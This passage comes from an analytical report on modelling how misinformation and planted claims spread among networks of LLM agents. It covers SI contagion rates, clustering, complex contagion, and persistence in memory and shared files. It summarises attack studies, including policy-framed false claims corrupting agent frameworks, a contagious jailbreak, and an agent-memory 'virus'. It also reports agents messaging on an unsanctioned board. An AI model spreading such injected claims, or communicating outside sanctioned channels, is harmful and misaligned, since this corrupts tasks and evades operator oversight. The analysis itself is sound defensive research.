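A count also doesn't show whether several reports share one source, as the billing agent's two did. Who the peers are matters too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often models abandoned a correct answer for a majority's wrong one, and found that the rate depended on the majority's credentials and on whether the model had the same standing. An agent may therefore respond differently to three supervisors than to three anonymous supporters, even though m is the same.

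Accounting for agents' memory would require a larger change to the calculation. The formula for F multiplies the chances of declining at each level, which is correct only if earlier refusals do not affect an agent's next decision. An agent that remembers rejecting a claim twice might be harder to persuade the third time, or it might begin to doubt itself. Its response would then depend on the order and timing of the exposures as well as on m and k.

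The direct evidence that agents' responses depend on the number of contacts comes from four slogans, one prompt and one small model. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist if the wording changed. They suggest refining the measurement until the predictions match the simulations, first with a separate response for each persona and then with one that depends on the agent's history.

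On a regular network this would take relatively few queries. An agent with five neighbours has only five non-zero values of m, so 200 queries for each value makes 1,000 per item, or 32,000 if each of 32 personas has to be measured separately. The same number of queries could test whether presentation matters, by showing agents three endorsements either as a stated count or as three separate messages. If the separate messages acted independently and the count did not, the choice between the SI model and a response function would depend on how the software displays messages.

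## Whether a fitted rate describes the agent

An operator who knew how readily each persona adopts an item could calculate the item's spread in any network of those personas, but only if that rate is a property of the agent and stays the same when the network, the item or the other agents change. Tian and colleagues estimated their personas' rates in two ways, and the results differed by a factor of three to four. Arithmetic accounts for most of the difference for receptive agents, but the difference for reluctant agents is harder to explain.

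### Two estimates of the same rate

Tian and colleagues estimated sharing rates directly from agents outside any network. They asked each of the 32 personas ten times whether it would share each of 50 news reports, half about peaceful events and half about violent ones. Across these 16,000 answers, the average sharing rate was 0.0533 for the reluctant group and 0.8154 for the receptive group. Fitting the mean-field equation to the infection curves gave lower rates, 0.01269 and 0.28520. The direct rate is 4.2 times the fitted one for reluctant agents and 2.9 times for receptive ones.

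The direct rate is an adoption probability, p, and the fitted rate is a transmission rate, τ, so they need not be equal. But the usual conversion for a single round, τ = −log(1 − p), widens the gap between them. It turns 0.8154 into 1.69, almost six times the fitted rate.

The gap disappears once the calculation includes what happens after the first infection. For a large network of receptive agents with five neighbours each, the mean-field equation with τ = 0.8154 has an early growth rate of 5 × 0.8154, or 4.08 per round, which multiplies the number of infected agents by 59 in one round. This factor is unrealistically large because the equation allows newly infected agents to infect others within the same round. If they must wait until the next round, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 4.08, or about 5.1, still assuming homogeneous mixing.

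The second correction accounts for links to agents that are already infected, and it replaces k with k − 2, as in continuous time. Each round then multiplies the number of mixed links by 1 + (k − 2)p, which is 3.45 here. The mean-field equation gives the same growth per round when τ is log(3.45)/5, or about 0.25, compared with the fitted rate of 0.285. An exact match would be surprising, since this calculation covers only early growth in a network without reluctant agents.

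The next table shows how the corrections affect a whole outbreak, assuming as before that three quarters of 128 agents are receptive and one agent starts infected. The middle row shows the results of applying the edge-based method in rounds.

| Calculation | Half the network infected | Infected after 2 rounds | Infected after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field equation, direct rates | Round 1.6 | 67% | 99% |
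| Edge-based method in rounds, direct rates | Round 4.1 | 9% | 98% |
| Mean-field equation, fitted rates | Round 4.7 | 6% | 86% |

The outbreak in the first row is impossible. A seed with five neighbours could lead to at most 26 infected agents after two rounds, even if every agent shared the news at the first opportunity, but the equation gives about 85. The second row uses the same direct rates and reaches the halfway point only about half a round before the fitted curve, without being fitted to the infection data.

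For receptive agents, the direct rate is therefore better to reuse, because the fitted rate depends on the number of neighbours and the timing of the rounds as well as the persona. If the same agents had 20 neighbours each, early growth would be 15.7-fold per round. Reproducing that growth with the mean-field equation would require a τ of 0.14, about half the value fitted at five neighbours.

### The reluctant agents

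Neither correction removes the gap in the last column of the table. By round 15, nearly every agent has adopted the news under the direct rates, but 14% have not under the fitted equation, and almost all of those are reluctant agents.

Waiting for the next round has little effect on these agents because they mostly adopt late, when most of their neighbours have been infected for some time. A reluctant agent with four infected neighbours receives 40 exposures over ten rounds. It would have an 89% chance of adopting at 5.33% per exposure, compared with 40% at the fitted rate.

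One likely cause is the software's rule against asking agents whose neighbours had all received the news, which would have prevented many of the 40 exposures. The difference in reports may also have contributed, since the direct rates came from 50 reports and the infection curves from ten.

A third possibility is that personas in the reluctant group differed in how likely they were to share. If one persona in ten shared 53% of the time and the other nine never shared, the group's average would still be 5.3%, but only a tenth of the group would have adopted after 40 exposures. Rerunning the simulation without the stopping rule would show how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from differences within the group.

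### A rate that changes with the network

Xie and colleagues fitted an adoption probability to four different networks, so their results can show whether it stays constant. In their model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the item by round t, and it changes according to

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − Π(1 − β·s_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the probability that an agent adopts the item after one exposure, called p elsewhere, and δ is the share of adopters that drop the item each round. When δ is zero, this is the SI model in rounds, with the added assumption that neighbours' states are independent.

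Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials per network. The item was a randomly generated, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword.

| Network | Agents whose messages each agent reads | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Four for the hub, one for the others | 0.67 | 0 |
| One-way chain | One (none for the first agent) | 0.92 | 0.005 |
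| Chain with some links back | At most two | 0.85 | 0.020 |
| Complete network | Four | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The fitted curves typically missed the observed ones by only 3 to 7 percentage points. But rearranging the links lowered the fitted β from 0.92 to 0.37, so β is not a property of the agent.

Agents may give each message less weight when they read more of them. At a β of 0.37, an agent whose four neighbours all pass on the codeword copies it 84% of the time, close to the 92% for an agent in the chain with a single source. The agents could be responding partly to the fraction of their messages that contain the codeword, as Baumann and Starnini's agents shared less when they had more silent contacts. If so, β will differ between a coordinator with many contacts and a worker with one, even in the same network.

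The data are too limited to establish that the fitted rate, β, describes the agent. The first of the five rounds supplied the starting level, which left four points to fit two parameters. In the star and the complete network, nearly every agent was infected by the end, and points on a plateau barely constrain β. The fit also started every agent at the average infection level, which left out where the codeword had entered. In the one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its modelled probability of infection could never rise above that average. Some of the variation in β may come from assuming this uniform start.

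Xie and colleagues also tried a continuous-time form of the infection term, in which β is a rate. It fitted the chain much worse, but they had capped β at 1. A rate of 1 gives a 63% chance of adoption from one infected neighbour over a round, and a 92% chance would require a rate of about 2.5. The poor fit is therefore weak evidence against the continuous-time form.

The codeword was a sensible way to check the paths messages take, because it can't appear by coincidence, but it is a poor stand-in for a false claim. An agent can copy a meaningless label without being persuaded of anything, and has no reason to object to it.

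Xie and colleagues avoided that problem by fitting the same equation to logs of real attacks on six software frameworks for connecting agents. β was 0.22 and 0.47 in the two frameworks that arrange agents in a star, and 0.59 and 0.99 in the two that arrange them in a chain. These numbers are rough, since the average squared error across the six frameworks corresponds to a miss of about 17 percentage points, but they suggest that knowing the shape of a network isn't enough to choose β either. Adding a claim-checking filter between the agents in one of the star frameworks lowered β from 0.42 to 0.07 without changing the agents themselves. Xie and colleagues therefore describe β and δ as summaries that capture differences in role, task or time only indirectly.

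### Persona, topic and language model

*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* gives reason to doubt that personas differ in the same way on every item. If they did, one rate per persona would still be enough within a fixed network. GPT-4o rewrote ten news items under 21 personas, 30 times in succession for each combination, and an automated auditor counted how many of ten facts were missing after each rewrite. The young parent persona lost 5.5 facts on average, and personas such as medical experts and investigative journalists lost fewer than two.

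The averages don't show reversals in particular combinations of persona and item. The politically neutral news agency persona preserved the facts of most items but not those of one story about education. On a different education story, 20 of the 21 personas lost at most one fact on average, while the crime story lost an average of 4.2. The experiment provides no adoption rates because it measured distortion and required every agent to pass the story on. If adoption varies in the same way, an operator would have to measure all 210 combinations, not just 21 persona rates and 10 item rates.

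*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) lists several simulations from the growing work on personas and misinformation, including one by Lin and colleagues on how open-mindedness and ideology affect a community's response to misinformation and to its correction.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found a simpler pattern in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how many accepting peers it took to make adoption more likely than not. A plausible forecast needed three peers if they were experts and more than nine if they were unreliable. Agents with credulous personas needed only one peer, and agents with hardened personas never adopted the forecast. The threshold also depended on what the agents expected, as a forecast of 22°C needed more accepting peers when the prompt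 had mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap.

Across 27 combinations of forecast, source and persona, adding a separate effect for each factor explained 92% of the variation in the number of peers needed with Qwen and 80% with Mistral. This is the best evidence that a measurement of a persona can be reused. An operator could estimate how far the persona shifts the threshold, then add the effects of the claim and its source, without testing every combination. However, this measurement is a shift in a threshold, and a model with a fixed rate per link has no threshold. Temperature forecasts also don't involve the loyalties and expertise that changed the ranking of the 21 personas from topic to topic.

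The wording of a false claim can matter as much as its content. When Xie and colleagues attacked the LangChain framework, a bare false claim corrupted the final result in at most 3% of tasks, but claims presented with phrases such as "per company policy" did so in 85–97%. A rate measured on the bare claim would have been far too low for claims presented this way.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) varied the policy statement, the network and the language model together across 4,400 runs. In each run, one or two agents spent ten rounds trying to persuade the others about one of 55 statements. Each network had 18 to 42 agents, all running the same model, which was one of four from OpenAI and Google. After every round, each agent answered a seven-point question, scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

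Some patterns held across all four models. Agents ended up more favourable to statements about climate and economic policy than to those about culture and social norms. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, each message an agent saw directly from the supporter was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055 in the agent's next score, and each one from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. These effects had the same direction in every model, and their size differed between models by only about a factor of two.

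With a single persuader, the effect per message was close to zero, between −0.0007 and +0.0007. Yet in the four sparser networks, 69–83% of agents moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader over the run. The first few messages may have caused most of this movement, in which case counting the later ones would explain little. Whatever the reason, the number of recent exposures didn't predict how far an agent moved, although it should have if each exposure had a fixed effect. The same kind of message also had a measurable effect only when another agent was arguing against it.

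*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* found that only 22–52% of agents in the densest network moved towards a lone persuader. Each agent's starting opinion was set by its position relative to the persuader, so the effect of density can't be separated from the effect of prior stance. The result is therefore not clear evidence of another response that weakens as contacts increase. In the runs with two persuaders, the average opinion stayed close to the language model's answer with no network or messages, which suggests that agents drift towards their model's default answer when the pressures on them roughly balance.

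All of these rates depend on the receiver, but in a network that mixes language models, the sender may matter too. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) put agents with different models on a simulated social network and rotated which model played which persona. With four models present, an agent's model accounted for 31.7% of the variation in how many comments the agent's posts received, and its persona accounted for 5.6%. The same persona drew 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Mistral's Magistral-Small than on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

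Agents may comment on a post to disagree with it, so a comment doesn't show adoption. But agents can only adopt what they read, so a model whose posts attract attention will probably create more exposures. The share explained by the model grew from 10.2% with two models to 31.7% with four, so this sender effect depended on which other models were present. The two-rate equation treats every infected agent as equally infectious. It was fitted to a network running on one model and would need more rates for a network with several.

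### How unlike agents distort an estimate

If an operator uses an average to account for varying rates, that average will change during an outbreak, because receptive agents adopt first and the remaining agents are more reluctant. For example, 200 agents might each receive one exposure per round. Half might adopt with a probability of 50% per exposure, and the other half with a probability of 5%.

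| Round | Still susceptible at the start | New adoptions | Apparent adoption probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 55 | 28% |
| 2 | 145 | 30 | 21% |
| 3 | 115 | 17 | 15% |
| 4 | 98 | 11 | 11% |
| 5 | 88 | 7 | 8% |

No agent's behaviour has changed, but a researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that agents grow tired of the claim or learn to reject it, and add a recovery or immunity term to explain the slowdown. Fitting a separate rate to each of two groups solves the problem if both groups are uniform, but if the groups are mixed, each group's rate falls in the same way.

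Estimating the adoption probability from a log of individual decisions introduces a related bias, because agents keep making decisions until they adopt, so those less likely to adopt contribute more decisions to the log. Suppose half of a group always adopts and the other half adopts 25% of the time. The average probability is 62.5%. But agents in the first half make one decision each and those in the second half make four on average, so only 40% of the logged decisions are adoptions. This may be one reason why Tian and colleagues' three-parameter logistic model did badly, especially for the receptive group, where its error was 0.129, compared with 0.013 for the reluctant group.

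Pooling can also make repeated exposure look more powerful than it is. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model of a population divided into groups. Within each group, a susceptible member's risk rises in proportion to the number of infected members, as in the SI model, but some groups have much higher transmission rates than others. Groups with many infected members usually have high rates, so comparing them with groups that have few infected members also compares high rates with low ones.

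In one of their examples, groups of 20 have rates between 0.01 and 10, and low rates are far more common. Averaged over all groups, the risk to a susceptible member rises from about 0.15 with five infected members to 24 with seven. Someone who saw only these averages would infer a threshold at six infected members, although no group has one.

The same thing can happen when researchers combine items. Suppose a catchy claim has an adoption probability of 50% per exposure and a dull one 5%, and each exposure acts independently. The dull claim seldom spreads far enough to give an agent three infected neighbours, so most of the decisions with three infected neighbours concern the catchy claim:

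| | Decisions with one infected neighbour | Decisions with three infected neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Catchy claim | 50 of 100 adopt | 788 of 900 adopt |
| Dull claim | 45 of 900 adopt | 14 of 100 adopt |
| Both together | 9.5% adopt | 80% adopt |

If one exposure worked 9.5% of the time, three independent exposures would work 26% of the time. The pooled figure of 80% looks like strong reinforcement between neighbours, but neither claim shows this by itself.

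Differences between agents make later exposures look weaker, while differences between items or groups can make additional infected neighbours look more persuasive. In a data set with both, these distortions could partly cancel, and a constant rate could then fit the curve well. Researchers can avoid both distortions by measuring a separate response function for each persona and item.

### Switching without the item

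Even a rate estimated from identical agents and a single item can include changes that would have happened without the item. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using debates between three agents. One agent had read a false passage pointing to a wrong answer, and none was trying to deceive the others. The debates covered common-sense, moral and factual questions, and the agents ran on one of three openly available models.

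Becker and colleagues calculated how often each agent that had not read the passage switched to the answer of another agent it disagreed with. Between the first and second turns, these agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer less often than to an ordinary peer's in all nine combinations of model and question type, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. This is partly because an ordinary peer who disagrees is usually right. Between the second and third turns there was no difference.

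The misinformed agent still drew more switches per debate (0.17–0.53) than an ordinary peer (0.03–0.15) because it disagreed far more often. It differed from a given peer in 50–93% of cases, while ordinary agents differed from one another in 7–39%. Dividing switches by debates would therefore make the false answer look several times as contagious as an ordinary one. The SI model's adoption probability is a rate per exposure of a susceptible agent, which is closer to switches per disagreement, and by that measure the false answer had no advantage.

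If this holds more widely, much of the adoption probability may describe how readily an agent gives way to any peer. An operator could estimate that part using harmless disagreements before any false claim appeared, but speaking order would have to stay the same, because the misinformed agent persuaded a peer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Some misinformation did spread between agents. On the moral questions, debates with one misinformed agent were 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote among three agents that had not talked to each other, one of which had read the same passage as the misinformed agent.

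To measure how much switching the item itself causes, experimenters need a control in which nobody plants it. Let a be the chance that an agent with one infected neighbour states the false answer in a given round, and c the chance that it does so in the control. If the two causes act independently, the contribution of the exposure is

p = (a − c)/(1 − c)

If a is 6% and c is 4%, p is only 2.1%. Among agents with five neighbours, an outbreak would grow about twelvefold in its first 15 rounds at 6% per exposure, but only 2.5-fold at 2.1%. The background rate of 4% alone would lead 46% of the agents to state the false answer at least once in 15 rounds. If the experimenters counted those agents as permanently infected, the number of infected agents would rise even if no agent had influenced another.

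Whether a control is needed depends on the item. An agent can't share a news report it has never received, and it won't produce a random codeword by chance, so background switching is not a problem for Tian and colleagues' infection counts or the codeword trials. Background switching does matter for wrong answers to two-option questions, common misconceptions, and opinions a language model already leans towards. Harmful actions also need a baseline, such as the normal tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

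The control should keep the number of messages and the speaking order the same but replace the planted claim with an ordinary difference of opinion. Removing the infected agent instead would leave one fewer participant in the discussion, and that alone might make the remaining agents change their answers less often.

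## Whether clustered ties slow or help the spread

In a random regular graph, an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of one another. Deployed agents are more likely to belong to teams in which everyone reads everyone else's messages. Rearranging the same links into teams slows an item's spread if exposures act independently, as in the SI model, but can make it spread further if agents wait for several neighbours to agree. Because the predicted effects are opposite, clustering is a useful way to test which assumption holds.

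### Triangles in a random graph and in a team

The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are themselves linked. Each linked pair forms a triangle with the agent. In a random regular graph of N agents with k neighbours each, the coefficient is about (k − 1)²/(Nk). There are Nk(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours across all agents, and multiplying this by the coefficient gives the number of linked pairs. Each triangle is counted three times, once for each of its agents, so the graph has about (k − 1)³/6 triangles, regardless of N.

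For 128 agents with five neighbours each, this gives about 11 triangles and a clustering coefficient of 0.025. The number of triangles varies from one random graph to the next. *When are random regular triangle-free graphs bipartite?* (2026) cites proofs by Bollobás and Wormald that this number approaches a Poisson distribution in large graphs, so most networks of this kind should have between 7 and 14 triangles.

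Suppose a company runs 130 agents in 26 teams of five. Each agent is linked to its four teammates and to one agent on another team, so every agent still has five neighbours. Six of the ten pairs among those neighbours are linked, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.6, and the network contains 260 triangles.

Agents in a network with few triangles still keep the same neighbours, so the network is not well mixed. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word, using behaviour extracted from four language models. On random regular networks with four neighbours per agent, agents based on one of the models, QwQ-32B, took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to reach consensus as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8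 times as long. For one pair of words, a population that never agreed under full mixing did agree on sparse networks, and this depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. Agreeing on a word differs from adopting a claim, but the result shows that lasting links can matter even where clustering is negligible.

### How triangles waste exposures

When exposures act independently, a link that closes a triangle carries the item to an agent that has probably already received it. Five infected agents in a large random regular graph with k = 5 typically have 17 links to susceptible agents. If the same five agents form a team in which all are linked to one another, 20 of their 25 link ends are used within the team, leaving only five links to susceptible agents.

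In a large network of these teams with randomly placed outside links, an item enters a team through one agent, spreads among the other four, and leaves through their outside links. Adding up the delays along the way gives an early growth rate of about 1.3τ, compared with 3τ in the random regular graph. If each contact gets only one chance to pass the item on, wide spread also requires a higher adoption probability.

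| | Random regular graph | Teams of five |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per agent | 5 | 5 |
| Triangles among 130 agents | About 11 | 260 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.025 | 0.60 |
| Early growth rate in the SI model | 3τ | About 1.3τ |
| Adoption probability needed with one chance per contact | 25% | About 37% |

In the SI model the item eventually reaches every agent, so the teams only delay it. If the item had only one chance to spread through each contact, and an adoption probability of one third, it would reach 65% of a random regular graph in a large outbreak but die out among the teams. The edge-based solution assumes that short loops are rare, so it would overstate the danger of such an item to a company organised in teams.

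### When agents wait for agreement

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagion, in which one source is enough, from complex contagion, which requires contact with two or more. The distinction depends on the number of sources rather than exposures, so an agent that needs 20 exposures on average before it adopts an item can still be part of a simple contagion if all 20 may come from the same neighbour.

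Their basic example is a ring in which each individual is linked to the two nearest on each side. Suppose everyone adopts a behaviour once two of their neighbours have. If two adjacent individuals adopt it, the neighbour they share on each side adopts it too, and the process repeats until the behaviour spreads around the whole ring. In a random regular graph, two linked adopters rarely share a neighbour, so the behaviour usually doesn't spread beyond them.

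A single long link across the ring is enough to carry a simple contagion to the far side, but Centola and Macy show that a behaviour that needs two sources requires three links between the same two neighbourhoods. Random rewiring is unlikely to put three links in the right places, and much more likely to break the local connections the behaviour spreads through. On a grid of 40,000 individuals with eight neighbours each, moderate rewiring could speed up the spread of behaviours with low thresholds, but past a critical amount of rewiring, the behaviour went from nearly always spreading to almost never spreading.

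Such an item would therefore stay within a team of five. Once two teammates had adopted it, the rest of the team would follow, but each outside neighbour would see only one infected agent and would not adopt it. If two teams shared two members, however, the item could pass between them. For complex contagion, clustering helps an item spread widely only if the clusters overlap enough.

Centola and Macy give credibility as one reason for complex contagion, since a surprising story seems less likely to be invented when several people tell it. Clusters make such confirmation common but less reliable, because in a triangle the second teller has often heard the story from the first. For example, the warehouse and customer-service agents both repeated one misread email.

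*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the prediction on 1,528 people. Centola assigned them to six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 members in each network. Everyone in a pair had the same number of "health buddies", but one network was clustered and the other random. When a participant registered for a health forum, each buddy received an email inviting them to join. On average, 54% of members registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation from a different buddy significantly raised the chance of joining.

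### How narrow the advantage is

Later work found that this result depends on special conditions. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) gave each exposure an adoption probability of p₁ until an individual had met a set number of different adopters, and p₂ after that. They compared rings with random regular networks of the same size and degree, running 100 simulations for each combination of settings. Random links reach more individuals, but clustered links more often expose an individual to enough adopters for p₂ to apply.

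Clustered networks spread a behaviour to at least 5% more of the population in at most 22% of the combinations where p₂ was no lower than p₁. The share was highest with ten neighbours, a threshold of two adopters, and adopters that influenced others for only one step. Clustering had this advantage only when p₂ was nearly twice p₁ or more. Wan and colleagues note that studies of people rarely find a ratio this large. They also argue that Centola's set-up favoured clustering, because people in his networks had few neighbours and an invitation emailed only once soon loses its influence.

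If adopters stay influential permanently, as in the SI model, clustering extends the spread only when p₁ is practically zero. With any appreciable p₁, the behaviour eventually spreads through the whole network, whether clustered or random, and usually does so faster in the random one. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches a compatible conclusion and recommends creating long ties instead of closing triangles to increase spread.

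LLM agents may fall inside the narrow region more often than people do, because some of their measured responses are steep. For three of the four posts that Baumann and Starnini tested, agents with three contacts shared at most 23% of the time when one contact had shared, but nearly always when all three had. Their simulations can't show whether clustering would have helped these posts spread, because the networks had few short loops. Baumann and Starnini also warn that their prediction method is less accurate on clustered networks.

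Whether clustered ties slow or help the spread could depend on how often the software asks an agent to decide. Suppose that one infected neighbour persuades an agent 5% of the time. If the agent decides only once for each new sharer, its chance of adopting depends heavily on whether a second neighbour shares too. If it decides again every round, one infected neighbour is enough to raise that chance to 54% within 15 rounds, as in the earlier example, and the agent no longer needs a cluster to adopt.

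### Experiments with LLM agents

Earlier experiments showed that the layout of an agent network matters, but they did not isolate the effect of clustering. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed attackers in networks of several shapes. In a star-shaped network, a single attacker spreading misinformation reduced the agents' accuracy from 95% to 67%. Highly connected networks were more vulnerable, and networks were safer when their agents were further from the attacker on average. Misinformation spread through whole networks, but agents collectively resisted biased and harmful content, so a layout that is dangerous for false claims may be less dangerous for harmful instructions.

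Men, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* that harmful content tended to fade out in large populations and in networks where some pairs of agents had no direct link. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false content from central agents running on Gemini-3.5-Flash spread faster and further, while false content from agents at the edge often stayed contained. A star and a chain differ in both the distances between agents and their numbers of neighbours, so none of these results isolates the effect of triangles.

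Banerjee and Moghaddas varied clustering while keeping the average number of neighbours fixed. They ran their agents on Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B and read the chance of adoption directly from the model's scores for the words "ADOPT" and "DECLINE". The agents had the S-shaped responses mentioned earlier, with adoption close to zero at few endorsements and rising steeply around a threshold.

Less plausible claims had higher thresholds. By interpolation, Mistral needed 2.1 peers to become more likely than not to accept a forecast of 22°C in Boston, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Qwen's threshold was 3.3 peers for a 35-minute commute and 7.1 for a six-hour one. When Banerjee and Moghaddas shifted each curve by its threshold, the curves nearly coincided. Plausibility, source and persona therefore changed how many peers an agent needed much more than they changed the shape of its response curve.

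They then placed 30 agents on networks with an average of six neighbours and made 12% of them believers at the start. At each of 15 steps, every undecided agent saw what fraction of its neighbours believed, as a number out of ten, and decided again. Believers never changed their minds in this experiment. The clustered network was a ring with a clustering coefficient of 0.60, and the comparison network was randomly rewired, which reduced the coefficient to 0.20. They ran the experiment 100 times on each network.

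| Model and claim | Mean final spread, clustered | Mean final spread, random | Chance that a clustered run spread further than a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 | About 68% |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 | About 60% |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 | About 60% |

The last column, which counts tied results as half, follows from the effect sizes that Banerjee and Moghaddas report. Clustering made wide spread more likely, but individual runs varied so much that an operator could easily see the opposite in a single trial. All three differences were statistically significant and go against the SI model's prediction of slower spread on the ring.

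The contrast between the two networks arose partly from the choice of claim. In the main experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas used a forecast of 36°C, which is near the tipping point between claims that take over the population and claims that fail. A much more plausible forecast would have spread through both networks, and a much less plausible one through neither. The result shows that clustering can determine whether a borderline claim spreads, but not how many claims are borderline.

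The agents' persona also nearly described complex contagion. Each agent's prompt read "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", with an exception for clearly false claims. Clustering would presumably have slowed the spread among agents with the credulous persona, because they needed only one peer to accept a claim before they did. When tested individually, agents with the hardened persona declined the claim no matter how many peers had accepted it, so it should not spread among them on either kind of network. The clustering effect therefore depends on the intermediate persona that the experimenters wrote into the prompt.

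Because the random networks had only 30 agents, their clustering coefficient after rewiring was still eight times that of the 128-agent random regular graph, so the experiment may understate the difference between such a graph and a network of overlapping teams. Standard rewiring of this kind also gives agents unequal numbers of neighbours, so the experiment changed more than clustering. Banerjee and Moghaddas acknowledge that they tested two small models and two kinds of unverifiable prediction, and that facts or morally charged claims might behave differently.

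### Beliefs that outlast the pressure

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a belief survives without the agents that promoted it. In these runs, ordinary agents could drop the claim as well as adopt it. They gradually raised the share of permanent believers from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero. Once the whole population had adopted the claim, all the ordinary agents still held it after the last permanent believer was gone. The gap between the share of permanent believers needed to establish a claim and the share needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible forecasts, including 45°C.

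This supports the SI model's assumption of permanent infection, but only after nearly every agent has adopted the claim. A model with a constant recovery rate would not reproduce the result, because an agent's chance of dropping the claim depended on how many neighbours still held it. The prompt also favoured persistence by telling agents that they currently believed the claim and, at full consensus, that all ten peers still accepted it. The agents saw no correcting evidence, such as a thermometer reading. These runs used networks with hubs, so they don't show whether clustering makes a belief more persistent.

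### A test at equal degree

A cleaner test would run the same agents, with personas placed at random, on a random regular graph and on a network of overlapping teams, giving every agent the same number of neighbours in both. If exposures act independently, the item should spread more slowly among the teams. If it spreads further there, the agents are responding to agreement among their neighbours, and no choice of τ in the SI model will reproduce the difference. The test should cover both plausible and implausible claims, since the same language model could produce both outcomes.

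To run this test, Tian and colleagues' software would have to give each agent its neighbours' messages in one context, as members of a real team often receive them. It currently sends a separate prompt for each infected neighbour, which would make clustering slow the spread in any case.

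## Whether memory, shared files and tools break the model

In every network considered so far, an item passes directly from an infected agent to a neighbour. Memory can also keep an item after a conversation ends, shared files can pass it to later readers, and tools such as email can send it to agents not listed as neighbours.

Memory alone is largely compatible with the SI model. An agent without memory loses the item when the software clears its context, which amounts to fast recovery. An agent that saves the item in a notes file stays infected, as the SI model assumes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* followed 1,473 infected assistants and found that nearly all of them still had the item in memory up to 15 time steps later. These assistants could keep adding to their notes, whereas Gu and colleagues' agents had small image albums.

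Tools are a problem for the model mainly because an operator may not know which contacts they create. Redwood Research found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Wu and colleagues count shared networks and stored objects as sources of contact, as well as planned handovers.

Even rare contacts of this kind can spread an item between networks that look separate. Suppose a company runs two departments of 128 agents with no links between them, and every agent in the first is infected. In the SI model, the second department never gets infected. But if each infected agent has a one in 1,000 chance per round of infecting an agent in the second department through a tool, the item reaches that department after about eight rounds on average. The model could include such contacts as extra links, but only if somebody knew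 about them.

### A pool of infected files

Shared files need a second equation, because a file can go on exposing readers after its author has recovered. An infected file is one that contains the item in a form that could make a reader adopt it. Let F be the number of infected files in circulation per agent. Each infected agent writes w infected files per step. Agents open each file b times per step, and each reading makes a susceptible agent adopt the item with probability p. Files drop out of circulation at rate d, as people delete them or stop sharing them. If every agent is equally likely to open every file, then

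dE/dt = pbF(1 − E)

dF/dt = wE − dF

When files disappear quickly, F stays close to wE/d. Substituting this into the first equation gives the mean-field equation of the SI model, with kτ equal to pbw/d. The SI model can therefore describe agents that read one another's files immediately and then discard them.

When files last longer, the item spreads more slowly than the substitution suggests, because readers take time to open them. Early in an outbreak, E and F grow at the same rate λ, and the two equations give λ(λ + d) = pbw. In an invented example, an infected agent writes an infected file every five steps (w = 0.2), each file gets a reader every ten steps (b = 0.1), and a reader adopts the item 80% of the time (p = 0.8). If files stay in circulation for 20 steps on average (d = 0.05), each step that an agent spends infected eventually leads to 0.32 further infections. The outbreak would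 double every 2.2 steps if those infections happened at once, but with the delay it doubles every 6.7 steps.

Growth is also less sensitive to changes in the rates than in the SI model, where it is proportional to τ. If files never disappear, the growth rate λ is the square root of pbw, so it rises by only 41% when agents write twice as many infected files.

### Clearing memories and clearing files

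Suppose operators clear each infected agent's memory at rate γ, which makes the agent susceptible again and adds −γE to the first equation. An infected agent writes w/γ infected files before the reset, and early in the outbreak each file infects pb/d agents before it drops out of circulation. The reproduction number is therefore

R = (w/γ)·(pb/d)

With the numbers above, each file infects 1.6 agents on average. Clearing each memory every ten steps leaves R at 3.2. To stop the spread, operators would have to clear memories about every three steps, or every six if they also removed files twice as fast.

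Resetting every agent at the same moment might not work either, because infected files can remain in circulation. A single infected file has a 62% chance of infecting at least one agent before it disappears, and that agent then writes infected files of its own. Deleting the files without clearing the agents' memories also fails, because infected agents soon write more.

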